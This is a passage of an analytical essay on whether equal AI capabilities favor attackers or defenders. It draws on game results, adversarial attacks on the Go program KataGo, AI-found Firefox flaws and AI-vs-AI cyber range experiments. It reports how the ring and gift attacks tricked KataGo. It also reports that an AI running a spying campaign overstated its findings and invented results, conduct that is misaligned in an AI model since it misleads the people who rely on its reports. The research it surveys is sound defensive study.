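Moving first helps in many of these games, but not all. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile. From the position in the table, every opening move gives the opponent a winning reply. In hold'em, the dealer acts last in every betting round except the first, so he usually sees what his opponent does before deciding. Moving first could likewise help an attacker if it catches the defender unprepared, or hurt him if it shows her what he is doing.

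We also shouldn't count the draws and wins in the table to estimate how real conflicts would end. Mathematicians solve the games they can manage, and people prefer games that give both sides a reasonable chance. When a game turns out to be lopsided, people often change the rules, but nobody does that in war to give the defender an even chance. Hex players, for example, commonly let the second player swap sides after seeing the first move, which gives the first player a reason to make a fair one. Renju, a tournament form of Gomoku, forbids the first player some of the strongest moves.

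### Buying back the first move in Go

In Go, Black moves first, and White gets bonus points, called komi, to compensate. Go associations have set komi largely from game results, and they raised it over the twentieth century as Black kept winning more than half of professional games. It is now 6.5 points in Japanese professional games and usually 7.5 in China. The half point prevents ties.

Komi is in effect an estimate of the game's value, and the better the players, the more a small error in it matters. Suppose perfect play on a full-size board gives Black a margin of seven points. If both players were perfect, Black would win every game by half a point with a komi of 6.5, and White would with a komi of 7.5. Two amateurs would barely notice the difference, because they often make mistakes worth much more than a point. A komi of seven would make every perfect game a tie, but people would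 have to know the game's exact value to choose it.

### Chess with equal players

Chess is the best-studied game in which players are very strong but nobody has proved the result of perfect play. White has an advantage among humans. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) puts White's score in high-level games at around 54% to 56%, counting a draw as half a win. Draws make up about 65% to 75% of games among elite players and 95% among the top chess programs.

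Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues tested equal players more directly in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns a game by playing against itself, given only the rules. The researchers trained it on ordinary chess and nine variants, then had it play itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move. Both sides had the same model and thinking time. The table gives results for ordinary chess and three of the variants. In "torpedo" chess, pawns can advance two squares on any move, not only their first.

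| Rules | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | White's score at 1 second | White's score at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Torpedo | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |

More thinking time produced more draws in all ten versions and brought White's score closer to 50%. This is the best evidence from games that equal skill can make a built-in advantage disappear. Two equally skilled players draw nearly every game, even though the one who moves first starts with a small advantage.

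But as both sides made fewer mistakes, White's wins fell by a smaller proportion than Black's. In torpedo chess at one second a move, White won 74% of the games that had a winner. At one minute a move, White won 88%. In ordinary chess the figure rose from 65% to 86%, though only 21 of the one-minute games had a winner.

Some rule changes also mattered much more than others. In AlphaZero's games at a minute a move, counting stalemate as a win reduced draws by less than one percentage point, although some players have long argued that it would make top-level chess much more decisive by removing one of the weaker side's ways to escape. Letting pawns move faster reduced draws by more than eight points. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* warns that the effects of rule changes are hard to predict, and AlphaZero had to learn each variant from scratch before anyone could measure them. A new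 military technology also changes what each side can do, but nobody can measure its effects by repeating a war thousands of times.

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiments, points out that the rising draw rate suggests all of these versions are draws with perfect play. The trend doesn't prove this, because Torpedo chess might contain a forced win for White that is too long for AlphaZero to find in a minute. Draws would then become more common as players learned to avoid simple mistakes, and disappear once players were good enough to find the win.

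### How big an advantage has to be

Chess can absorb a small advantage because being slightly ahead is usually not enough to win. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, fit a curve to its test games to show how large an advantage has to be. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives the numbers for a stage at which about a quarter of the material has left the board. If one side is ahead by x pawns on Stockfish's scale, its chance of winning is

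1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.199))

| Advantage, in pawns | Side ahead wins | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Engines rate White's first-move advantage at about 0.22 to 0.25 pawns, according to Qi. On this curve, White would win about 2% of games and Black about 0.2%. These figures are close to the 1.8% and 0.3% from AlphaZero's longer games, even though AlphaZero is a quite different program.

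Increasing a lead from half a pawn to one and a half pawns turns a probable draw into a probable win. With perfect players the change would be abrupt, because Zermelo's theorem implies that every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw. If conflicts between equal AIs had a similar threshold, a modest structural advantage might not help the attacker at all, while a slightly larger one might decide nearly every attack.

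The size of the threshold comes from the rules, which give a player who is behind several ways to draw, such as repeating the position three times. Qi proposes counting a repetition as a loss for White if White causes it. Applying the penalty to both players would be simpler, but in simulations it made White's first-move advantage considerably larger, because Black relies on repetition to draw. In Hex, which has no draws, any advantage is enough to win with perfect play.

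### Why engine championships start from unfair positions

Chess engines now draw so often from the normal starting position that games played from it hardly show which engine is stronger. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski describes a hobbyist's 100-game matches between two versions of Stockfish. They drew 98% of the games when each had a minute plus a small increment, and every game when they had twice as long. Uski concluded that chess was solved, but another forum member replied that even a 100% draw rate wouldn't strictly show that. High-level correspondence games, in which players have days for each move and can consult engines, are also all draws now, according to a remark accompanying a draft paper called *Chess is solved*.

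The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) starts its games from openings that favor one side because engines have become too strong for ordinary openings to separate them, according to the African Chess Confederation's account of the 2022 final. The engines play each opening twice, changing sides in between. Organizers try to avoid positions that are almost certain to be drawn and positions that the weaker side can't hold, but they sometimes choose a "busted" opening, which both engines win when they have the better side. For the 2025 final, two engines analyzed each candidate opening for about seven to ten minutes, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). Some of the 50 chosen lines came from a collection called Unbalanced Human Openings.

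Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that 81 of 100 games were draws in each of the two finals the chess engine Stockfish won in 2019. In 2026, when Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 41 wins to 23, only 36 games were draws. Engines had improved enormously in between, so weaker play probably doesn't explain the drop. Changing the starting positions led to more decisive games between nearly perfect players.

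In these finals, the result often depends more on which engine has the better side than on which engine is stronger. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes two games between Stockfish and Leela that began from the same French Defense position, and each engine won with White. Before 2025, no engine had won an opening from both sides in a final for a long time. It happened that year only because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a software bug.

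The better engine still wins the match as a whole. The Stockfish project announced in 2026 that version 19 is rated up to 44 points higher than version 18, enough to score about 56% against it, and wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses. When two engines are close to perfect, the slightly better one may gain nothing from an even starting position but still gain a lot from positions on the border between a draw and a win. A defender whose AI is slightly worse than the attacker's might therefore be safe in a comfortable position but lose in one that is already difficult.

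### What carries over to conflict

TCEC is fair because the engines swap sides, and poker is fair because the deal rotates, but software makers and attackers never trade places. If they played a chess opening that is lost for one side, and the software maker always had that side, the attacker would win every game despite their equal skill. Real opponents also start with different resources. Chess players start with identical pieces and differ only in who moves first, so the small effect of that difference in chess tells us little about a contest between a hospital with a thousand machines and an attacker with one.

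A draw in chess gives each player half a point, but a draw in a conflict favors the defender. If an attack on a hospital fails and nothing changes, the hospital has what it wanted and the attacker has wasted his effort. Equal AI would therefore favor the defender in a conflict that resembles chess, where there are many positions in which neither side can make progress. In a conflict that resembles Hex, one side has to win. Even an attempt to kill everyone with an engineered disease could end in something like a draw, if people stopped it early enough to leave the world much as it was.

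Games also have fixed rules and an agreed goal. Everyone who has solved a game started with a complete list of legal moves, but no such list exists for war or fraud. An attacker might find a move that nobody had thought of, and the defender might not know what he is trying to achieve. She could then misjudge her position badly while playing well by the rules she knows.

Poker and Stratego are closer to real conflict because they hide information. In Stratego, a board wargame, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reached a vastly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars, after projects costing millions had failed to match the best humans. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the program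 beat a four-time world champion 15 games to one, with four draws. It had trained on 163 million games against itself and used a second neural network to guess the hidden pieces.

That match was far from equal, so it doesn't show what happens between equal players. It does show that greater skill can make up for some hidden information, since part of the skill is inferring what the opponent has. When both players are equally good at this, they have to settle on randomized plans of the kind the minimax theorem describes. Programmers therefore aim for a pair of strategies near equilibrium in such games, as *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) notes, rather than a single best move for every position.

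When players randomize, the result is stable only on average. Ann has the better position in her card game, but Bob still comes out ahead in 44% of hands. Over a thousand hands, Ann can expect to win about $333, and Bob is very likely to lose money. A structural advantage like Ann's would show up clearly in fraud or spam, where the two sides meet millions of times, but in a conflict that happens only once, the side with the worse position could easily win.

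Superintelligent AI may also be a long way from perfect play. The chess engine Stockfish 18 is far better than any human, but its successor beats it. In Go, researchers have used planned attacks to defeat programs that were stronger than any human. Real conflicts are much more complicated than either game.

Suppose the game with stones starts with 1,001 stones, and each player can see the right move only when 100 or fewer remain. Both play at random until then, and each wins about half the time. If both learn to see twice as far, the odds hardly change. But once both can work out the whole pile, the first player wins every game. Similarly, equal gains in intelligence could leave the balance between attackers and defenders where it is for a long time, and then one more equal gain could decide the contest for whichever side its structure favors.

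## Whether new kinds of attack run out

Defenders can prepare for every possible attack only if the list of attacks is finite or at least predictable, while attackers who rely on novelty need it to keep growing. An attacker who finds one more memory error in a browser has a new instance of a kind of attack that browser makers have fought for decades. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a secret key by timing how long a computer took to use it. This was a new kind of attack, because designers had concentrated on the mathematics and not on how long the computation took.

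Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, drew the same distinction when he listed what AI might do for both sides. He thought finding new types of vulnerability would matter more than finding new individual vulnerabilities. He still expected AI to help defense more, because defenders depended more on slow human work than attackers did.

### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

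Programs with far superhuman skill at Go can still lose to opponents that play it badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained their attacker only against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could also consult this copy to predict KataGo's replies.

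The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained a second attacker against the repaired program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

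Amateurs can easily beat this attacker, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defense and two others by training new attackers against each. The second defense put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old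 type caused the weakness.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. Searching more positions helps KataGo against some of these attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 program won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions.

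Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them once they had appeared. But the last attacker needed only about a quarter of the computing that had gone into the program it was attacking, and it could also beat every earlier version of that program.

Later defenses have not settled whether new kinds of attack run out. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining two types of network cut the original ring attack's success from 70% to 24% in 24 recorded games. But KataGo's own defense also did well against the original attack and then failed against new ones. KataGo has since moved to a transformer design, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* credits with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but fewer mistakes in ordinary games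 would not show that it can withstand a new attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a population of different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in another competitive game. The methods made programs harder to exploit, but an attacker trained against any one of the resulting programs eventually won more than half its games.

### What the Go results show

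The ring, the gift and passing too early are three kinds of attack, and the researchers found many variants of the ring. New variants turned up almost every time someone trained a new attacker, but new kinds were rare. The count of kinds is open to dispute, because the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists one of the later ring attacks as a qualitatively new strategy, while their paper treats it as another variant.

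The dispute matters because whether attacks run out depends partly on how well the defender generalizes. A defender can close a whole kind of attack only by grasping what its instances have in common. A human beginner who has heard about the ring trick can treat all its variants as one attack and avoid them, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time, so the supply seemed endless.

KataGo is not superintelligent in the sense used here, because it is superhuman at only one game and can't notice that it keeps losing in the same way and ask why. The researchers also attacked a frozen copy that they could play as often as they liked. A superintelligent AI should be able to see what an amateur sees, at least after the first loss, but that would help little if the first loss were irreversible.

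The results do show that a program can be far better than humans on average and still have large weaknesses, and that neither its confidence nor its record against ordinary opponents reveals them. They also show that an attacker doesn't need to match the defender. LeCun argued that a specialized protective AI would beat a general one, but in these experiments the attacker was the specialized one. It had to beat only KataGo, and finding one weakness was enough to do that.

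### Whether software runs out of flaws

Software makers face a similar problem with individual flaws. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, each repair leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. If the number is practically unlimited, a repair barely affects an attacker's chances, and publishing it may do more harm than good.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla examined whether repairs use up the supply of flaws in a program. If they do, people should find fewer flaws as the program ages. Rescorla looked at several programs and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years.

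Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) found more encouraging evidence in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in the original code less and less often, so the number remaining was probably shrinking, though slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws that came to light, and 62% of all the flaws reported during the study were in the original code rather than in later changes.

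A maker's repairs also help more if attackers tend to find the same flaws as the maker. Suppose an attacker knows ten secret ways into a program. If the maker has a 6% chance of finding each one within a year, the attacker will probably still have about nine after that year. If the chance is 80%, the attacker will have about two left, and can't safely save a flaw for later.

Two studies from 2017 disagreed about how often human searchers independently find the same software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret flaws for which someone had written working attacks, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws from public records and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found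 by at least two parties within a year.

The samples probably explain much of the difference. A stockpile contains flaws that have stayed secret, so it leaves out flaws others find quickly. Public records contain many flaws that researchers reported for rewards, often after searching the same popular programs with similar tools. In both kinds of sample, most flaws found in a given year had only one finder.

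Mozilla is optimistic about AI largely because it expects this overlap to rise. In the announcement of its 271 repairs, Mozilla argues that attackers benefit from flaws that people can find but machines can't, because an attacker can spend months looking for just one. If AI cheaply finds everything a human expert could, that advantage disappears. But the gap could reopen if a better AI can find flaws that a weaker one can't.

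### What AI has found in Firefox

Firefox is a good test because many people had already searched it for flaws. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's security team who described decades of scrutiny and continuous automated testing. An Anthropic model then went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which led to 22 security fixes. Within about two months, a newer model, Mythos Preview, had found 271 more flaws, twelve times as many as the first model, although the two searches may have differed in size.

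According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not found them all. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 previously undisclosed flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Chrome, which people have also searched heavily, received fixes for a record 429 flaws in June, according to 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026).

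The drop from 271 flaws to 81 shows that the stock is shrinking quickly only if OpenAI's search, with a stronger model, was as thorough as the earlier one. The number of fixes in each release is no better as a guide, because Mozilla has changed how it counts them. In April, three public entries covered 316 flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that each such flaw now gets its own entry, so the public count could rise a hundredfold without Firefox becoming any less safe.

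The overlap between the flaws that different searches find would be more informative, but there is very little data on it. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer ran two cheaper Anthropic models for two minutes and reported eight flaws, two of which Mythos had also found, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Ottenheimer took this as evidence that Mythos was overrated. If the other six were real flaws that Mythos had missed, they would also be a sign that many remained, but eight flaws are too few to support either conclusion.

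The evidence on new kinds of flaw is more favorable to defenders. Mozilla doubts that future AI will find forms of vulnerability beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. Mozilla's experience so far supports this view. But an attack works by making a program do something its designers did not intend, and a program whose design people understand can still behave in ways they haven't thought of.

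Mozilla has also closed some kinds of attack entirely. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which other objects in a program inherit their behavior. Mozilla froze the templates instead of repairing each case. When it later read the logs of its AI searches, it saw that the AI had tried this route many times and failed every time. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes similar work to prevent a whole class of attacks that insert hostile code into web pages.

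A general defense can have flaws of its own. Firefox isolates code written by other companies, and one of the bugs that AI found was a gap in the part that checks data as it leaves the isolated area. Blocking one kind of attack therefore gave attackers some new code to search, though probably much less than it protected.

### Surprises in cryptography

Browsers change constantly, so flaws in them are unsurprising. Some encryption methods have hardly changed in decades, and many of the world's best mathematicians have tried to break them. If there were any defense against which no new kinds of attack remained, we might expect it to be one of these.

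Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two results, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

HAWK was still a candidate under evaluation by NIST, and the evaluation was meant to find attacks like this one. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model needed only about 60 hours. AES is a better example of a well-studied defense, since it has been a standard since 2001. The AI attacked a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. According to Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*, its attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than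 the best human one, but it sped up an existing line of attack rather than introducing a new kind.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are more serious, because they affect encryption that protects the internet now. The companies have restricted access to the details, so outsiders can't yet judge how new the methods are. But cryptographers knew they were relying on unproven beliefs, so even a brilliant new method would in one sense be a kind of attack they had considered, though the date and the method itself may have surprised them.

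Decades of failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. They show that a defense has survived the people who attacked it, but a better attacker may succeed. If superintelligent AI arrives, every such defense will have to be tested again against attackers who use it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), is fairly optimistic because the world is already moving from old encryption to new, so AI has become good at breaking codes at the best possible time. If the new methods survive, people will have better reason to trust them. His exception is the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which such encryption depends, in which case defenders would run out of options before attackers did.

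### Whether mature technology would end the surprises

Some people expect new kinds of attack to stop appearing once technology is mature, meaning that civilization has discovered nearly everything it can usefully build. Nobody could then invent an equivalent of the machine gun or the engineered virus, and a defender could in principle list every tool an attacker might have.

Go suggests that this would not be enough. Its rules fit on a page and have hardly changed in centuries, so in this sense it is a mature technology. Yet the ring attack surprised nearly everyone in 2022, because knowing all the legal moves is very different from knowing all the ways to combine them. Mature technology would likewise end surprises about what each tool can do, but people could keep finding unexpected ways to use the tools for much longer.

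New kinds of attack could run out where the defender can check everything. Nobody will find a way to beat a perfect checkers program, because its strategy accounts for every reply. A proof about a small piece of software can similarly cover every input, as long as its assumptions hold. A hospital with thousands of machines, employees and suppliers is much too complicated to check this way, so it has to rely on measures that work against many kinds of attack, such as air filters or offline backups.

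### What would settle it

Whether a program is running out of undiscovered flaws is easier to measure. Researchers could have each new AI model search the same old, unrepaired version of the program, using the same amount of computation. If even much better models found few flaws that earlier ones had missed, there would be few left to find.

Two teams could estimate how many flaws a program has from the overlap in what they find, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many they catch again. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are the same, the estimate is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. This works only if the searches are independent. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and each team finds 90 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. If 81 are the same, the estimate is 90 × 90 / 81 = 100, which misses nine tenths of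 the flaws. Two teams with the same AI could easily make this mistake, so they should also plant flaws of varying difficulty and count how many the AI finds.

In games, the gaps in a player's strategy can be measured exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exploitability, which is how much a player loses against the opponent best suited to beat them. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against someone who does the same, but loses every game to someone who always plays paper. Exploitability is zero only when no opponent could gain by changing strategy. Nobody can calculate it for Go, so researchers train attackers and see how well they do. If the resources needed to create a successful new attacker kept rising faster than those needed for the defense, the gaps would be closing for practical purposes.

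New kinds of attack are harder to count, partly because people disagree about what a kind is. One workable rule is to count two attacks as the same kind if a single general defense stops both, as freezing the templates did in Firefox. Researchers could then estimate the chance that the next discovery is of a new kind with the Good–Turing method, which statisticians also use to study unseen species. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of discoveries. If four of 1,000 attacks are the only examples of their kind, it is about 0.4%.

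That estimate assumes that the next search will resemble the earlier ones. An attacker who is looking for something new, or who has a much better AI, may do far better than 0.4%. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the count with each generation of AI. If several large improvements in AI produced thousands of new instances but no new kinds, the case for preparation would be much stronger. If each generation produced many new kinds, that would support the view that they will keep appearing. Even after a long run without new kinds, some doubt would remain about attacks that need to succeed only once.

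## What has happened in computer security with AI on both sides

Computer security is the closest thing to a live test of the four views. Researchers can run the same contest between attackers and defenders repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. But these experiments have been small, and in real attacks the two sides have rarely had equal AI.

### Contests between machines

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Automated systems scanned computers, installed patches and competed against each other on an isolated, purpose-built network, according to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026).

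In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams' AI systems had to work without human help to find and repair flaws that DARPA had planted in real open-source programs. The finalists found 54 flaws and repaired 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* from ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health research. DARPA put this at 86% found and 68% repaired, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The percentages for the final assume 63 planted flaws, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70, which lowers them to 77% and 61%. The finalists repaired about 80% of the flaws they found, compared with about two thirds in the semifinal. An average repair took 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152.

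These results support the view that preparation helps defenders, since repair was catching up with discovery. But nobody attacked the programs, and an attacker could use similar systems to look for flaws just as cheaply. The finalists also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. They produced 11 repairs for the Java programs and none for the C programs. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, they found 83 more flaws in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

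### Fifteen-minute matches

The 2025 study *Cybersecurity AI* tested AI attackers as well as defenders. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own computer and another to attack its opponent's, and all the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes. Teams scored points for capturing flags, which are hidden files that prove a break-in, and for keeping their own services running.

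| What counts as success | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attack: breaking into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Defense: repairing at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defense: the same, with all services kept running | 23.9% |
| Defense: the same, with no break-in either | 15.2% |

The defenders' large lead therefore depended on counting repairs even when a service had stopped running. Without those repairs, the attackers were slightly ahead, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'.

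Twelve matches ended in draws. In ten of the other eleven, the teams' attack scores were equal, so the team that kept its services running better won. Defensive agents frequently changed settings unrelated to any flaw and lost points for the disruption. A team could often have gained more by avoiding damage to its own computer than by improving its attacks.

These draws are weak evidence that stronger, equally matched AIs would also reach a stalemate, because two weak players can draw when neither can finish an attack. Some of these attackers ran out of time. In another set of matches between AI models, described in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), attacks also rarely succeeded, and the defenders did even worse at their own job.

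### Longer fights on larger networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the agents more time and a stronger model. They used two simulated networks, one modeled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider connected to a government agency. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network first with no defender, then with either another copy of Opus 4.6 or a smaller, specialized model defending it.

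| Network | Defender | Computers lost | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 | 4 hours |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 hours |
| Company | Smaller model | 11 | 5 hours |
| Healthcare and government | None | 16 | 48 hours |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 hours |
| Healthcare and government | Smaller model | 0 | 5 hours |

With Opus 4.6 on both sides, the attacker took over one network and made no progress on the other. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a full map of the network and administrative access to every computer, while the attacker had to discover the network for itself.

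The zeros on the second network are weaker evidence for AI defense than they look. The 48 hours without a defender covered several sessions, and in one four-hour session the attacker captured only three computers, so the shorter defended attacks might have achieved little anyway. When the smaller model defended, it put some of its protections in the wrong places, and the attack failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and other sensible precautions. A weaker AI held off a stronger one mainly because of this earlier work, which is good evidence that preparation favors defenders.

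On the company's network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed passwords across the system but neglected the security of its own monitoring software, which let the attacker back in. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own computer and could do nothing more.

In the same study, the attacker's success depended on how much of the network the defender covered. Without a defender, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags on a network of 30 computers. With a defender on just one computer, it still captured 18 to 21, depending on which computer was defended. When defenders covered all 30, the attacker captured none. One agent with access to the whole network provided this full coverage for $1.31 in computing costs, while 30 separate agents running the same model cost $63.

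This favors the view that structure decides the outcome, because partial coverage left the attacker many equally good ways in. The study's headline claim, that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, also leaves out the setups in which a single defender guarded one computer. The perfect defenses worked by making every server unreachable, so a hospital using them would also have locked its doctors out of its systems.

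The smaller model captured no flags when it attacked these simpler networks, but it defended two of them as well as Opus 4.6 did. Defense was evidently easier than attack on these networks, at least for an agent that already had access to every computer and didn't have to keep anything running.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on two networks, again a company's and a military one. Opus 4.6 attacked each network ten times, each time imitating one of five well-known state hacking groups and facing one of two defending models. The company's network lost between 2 and 12 computers in every attack. On the military network, every attack ended in a stalemate or a win for the defender. This pattern held whichever group the attacker imitated and whichever model defended.

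That is the clearest experimental support for the structure view, but the 20 fights took place on only two networks, which differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered. In eight of the ten defeats, the attacker also took control of a tool the defender was using to manage its computers. Adding defenses can therefore increase the attack surface, as Mozilla found when it isolated other companies' code in Firefox.

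Alias Robotics, which develops the agents, was involved in all of these attack-and-defense studies and would benefit if companies decide they need AI defenders. Simbian, which has a similar interest, reached a gloomier conclusion about current defenders. It gave several leading models records of real attacks and asked them to find the attackers. The best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 46%, below the pass mark of 50%, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*. Stronger models have been released since, but attackers can use them too.

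### Patches without a wave of attacks

Outside the laboratory, attackers automated nearly entire operations before most defenders did. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which an AI did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. *BlueSTAR* (2026) contrasts this with defense, where companies have automated the detection of intruders and some scripted responses but still leave larger decisions to people. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the attackers also needed people to check the AI's work, because it overstated its findings and invented some results.

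Software makers, including those behind Firefox and Chrome, have used AI to repair flaws on an unprecedented scale. By October 2026, major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and the project that maintains the core of Linux fixed more than a thousand in a month.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws by November 3, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

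We would expect this if preparation favors defenders, but also if attackers were merely slower to adopt AI. The number of patches is a poor measure of safety because each patch also helps attackers until people install it.

In a simple model, half of the remaining users install a patch every 30 days, and attackers need five days to turn the patch into a working attack. When the attack is ready, 89% of users are still exposed. The table shows what happens if AI makes one side or both five times faster.

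| Who gets five times faster | Users exposed when the attack is ready |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 89% |
| Both sides | 89% |
| Only attackers | 98% |
| Only defenders | 56% |

Equal gains in speed cancel out exactly in this model, as the old-balance view predicts, but the balance they restore leaves nearly everyone exposed. Defenders have a lot to gain from installing patches sooner, while attackers who are already quick gain little from more speed. So far, AI has helped more with finding and writing patches than with getting them onto every hospital's machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also thinks defenders can't yet let AI act as freely as attackers can.

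### The autumn attacks

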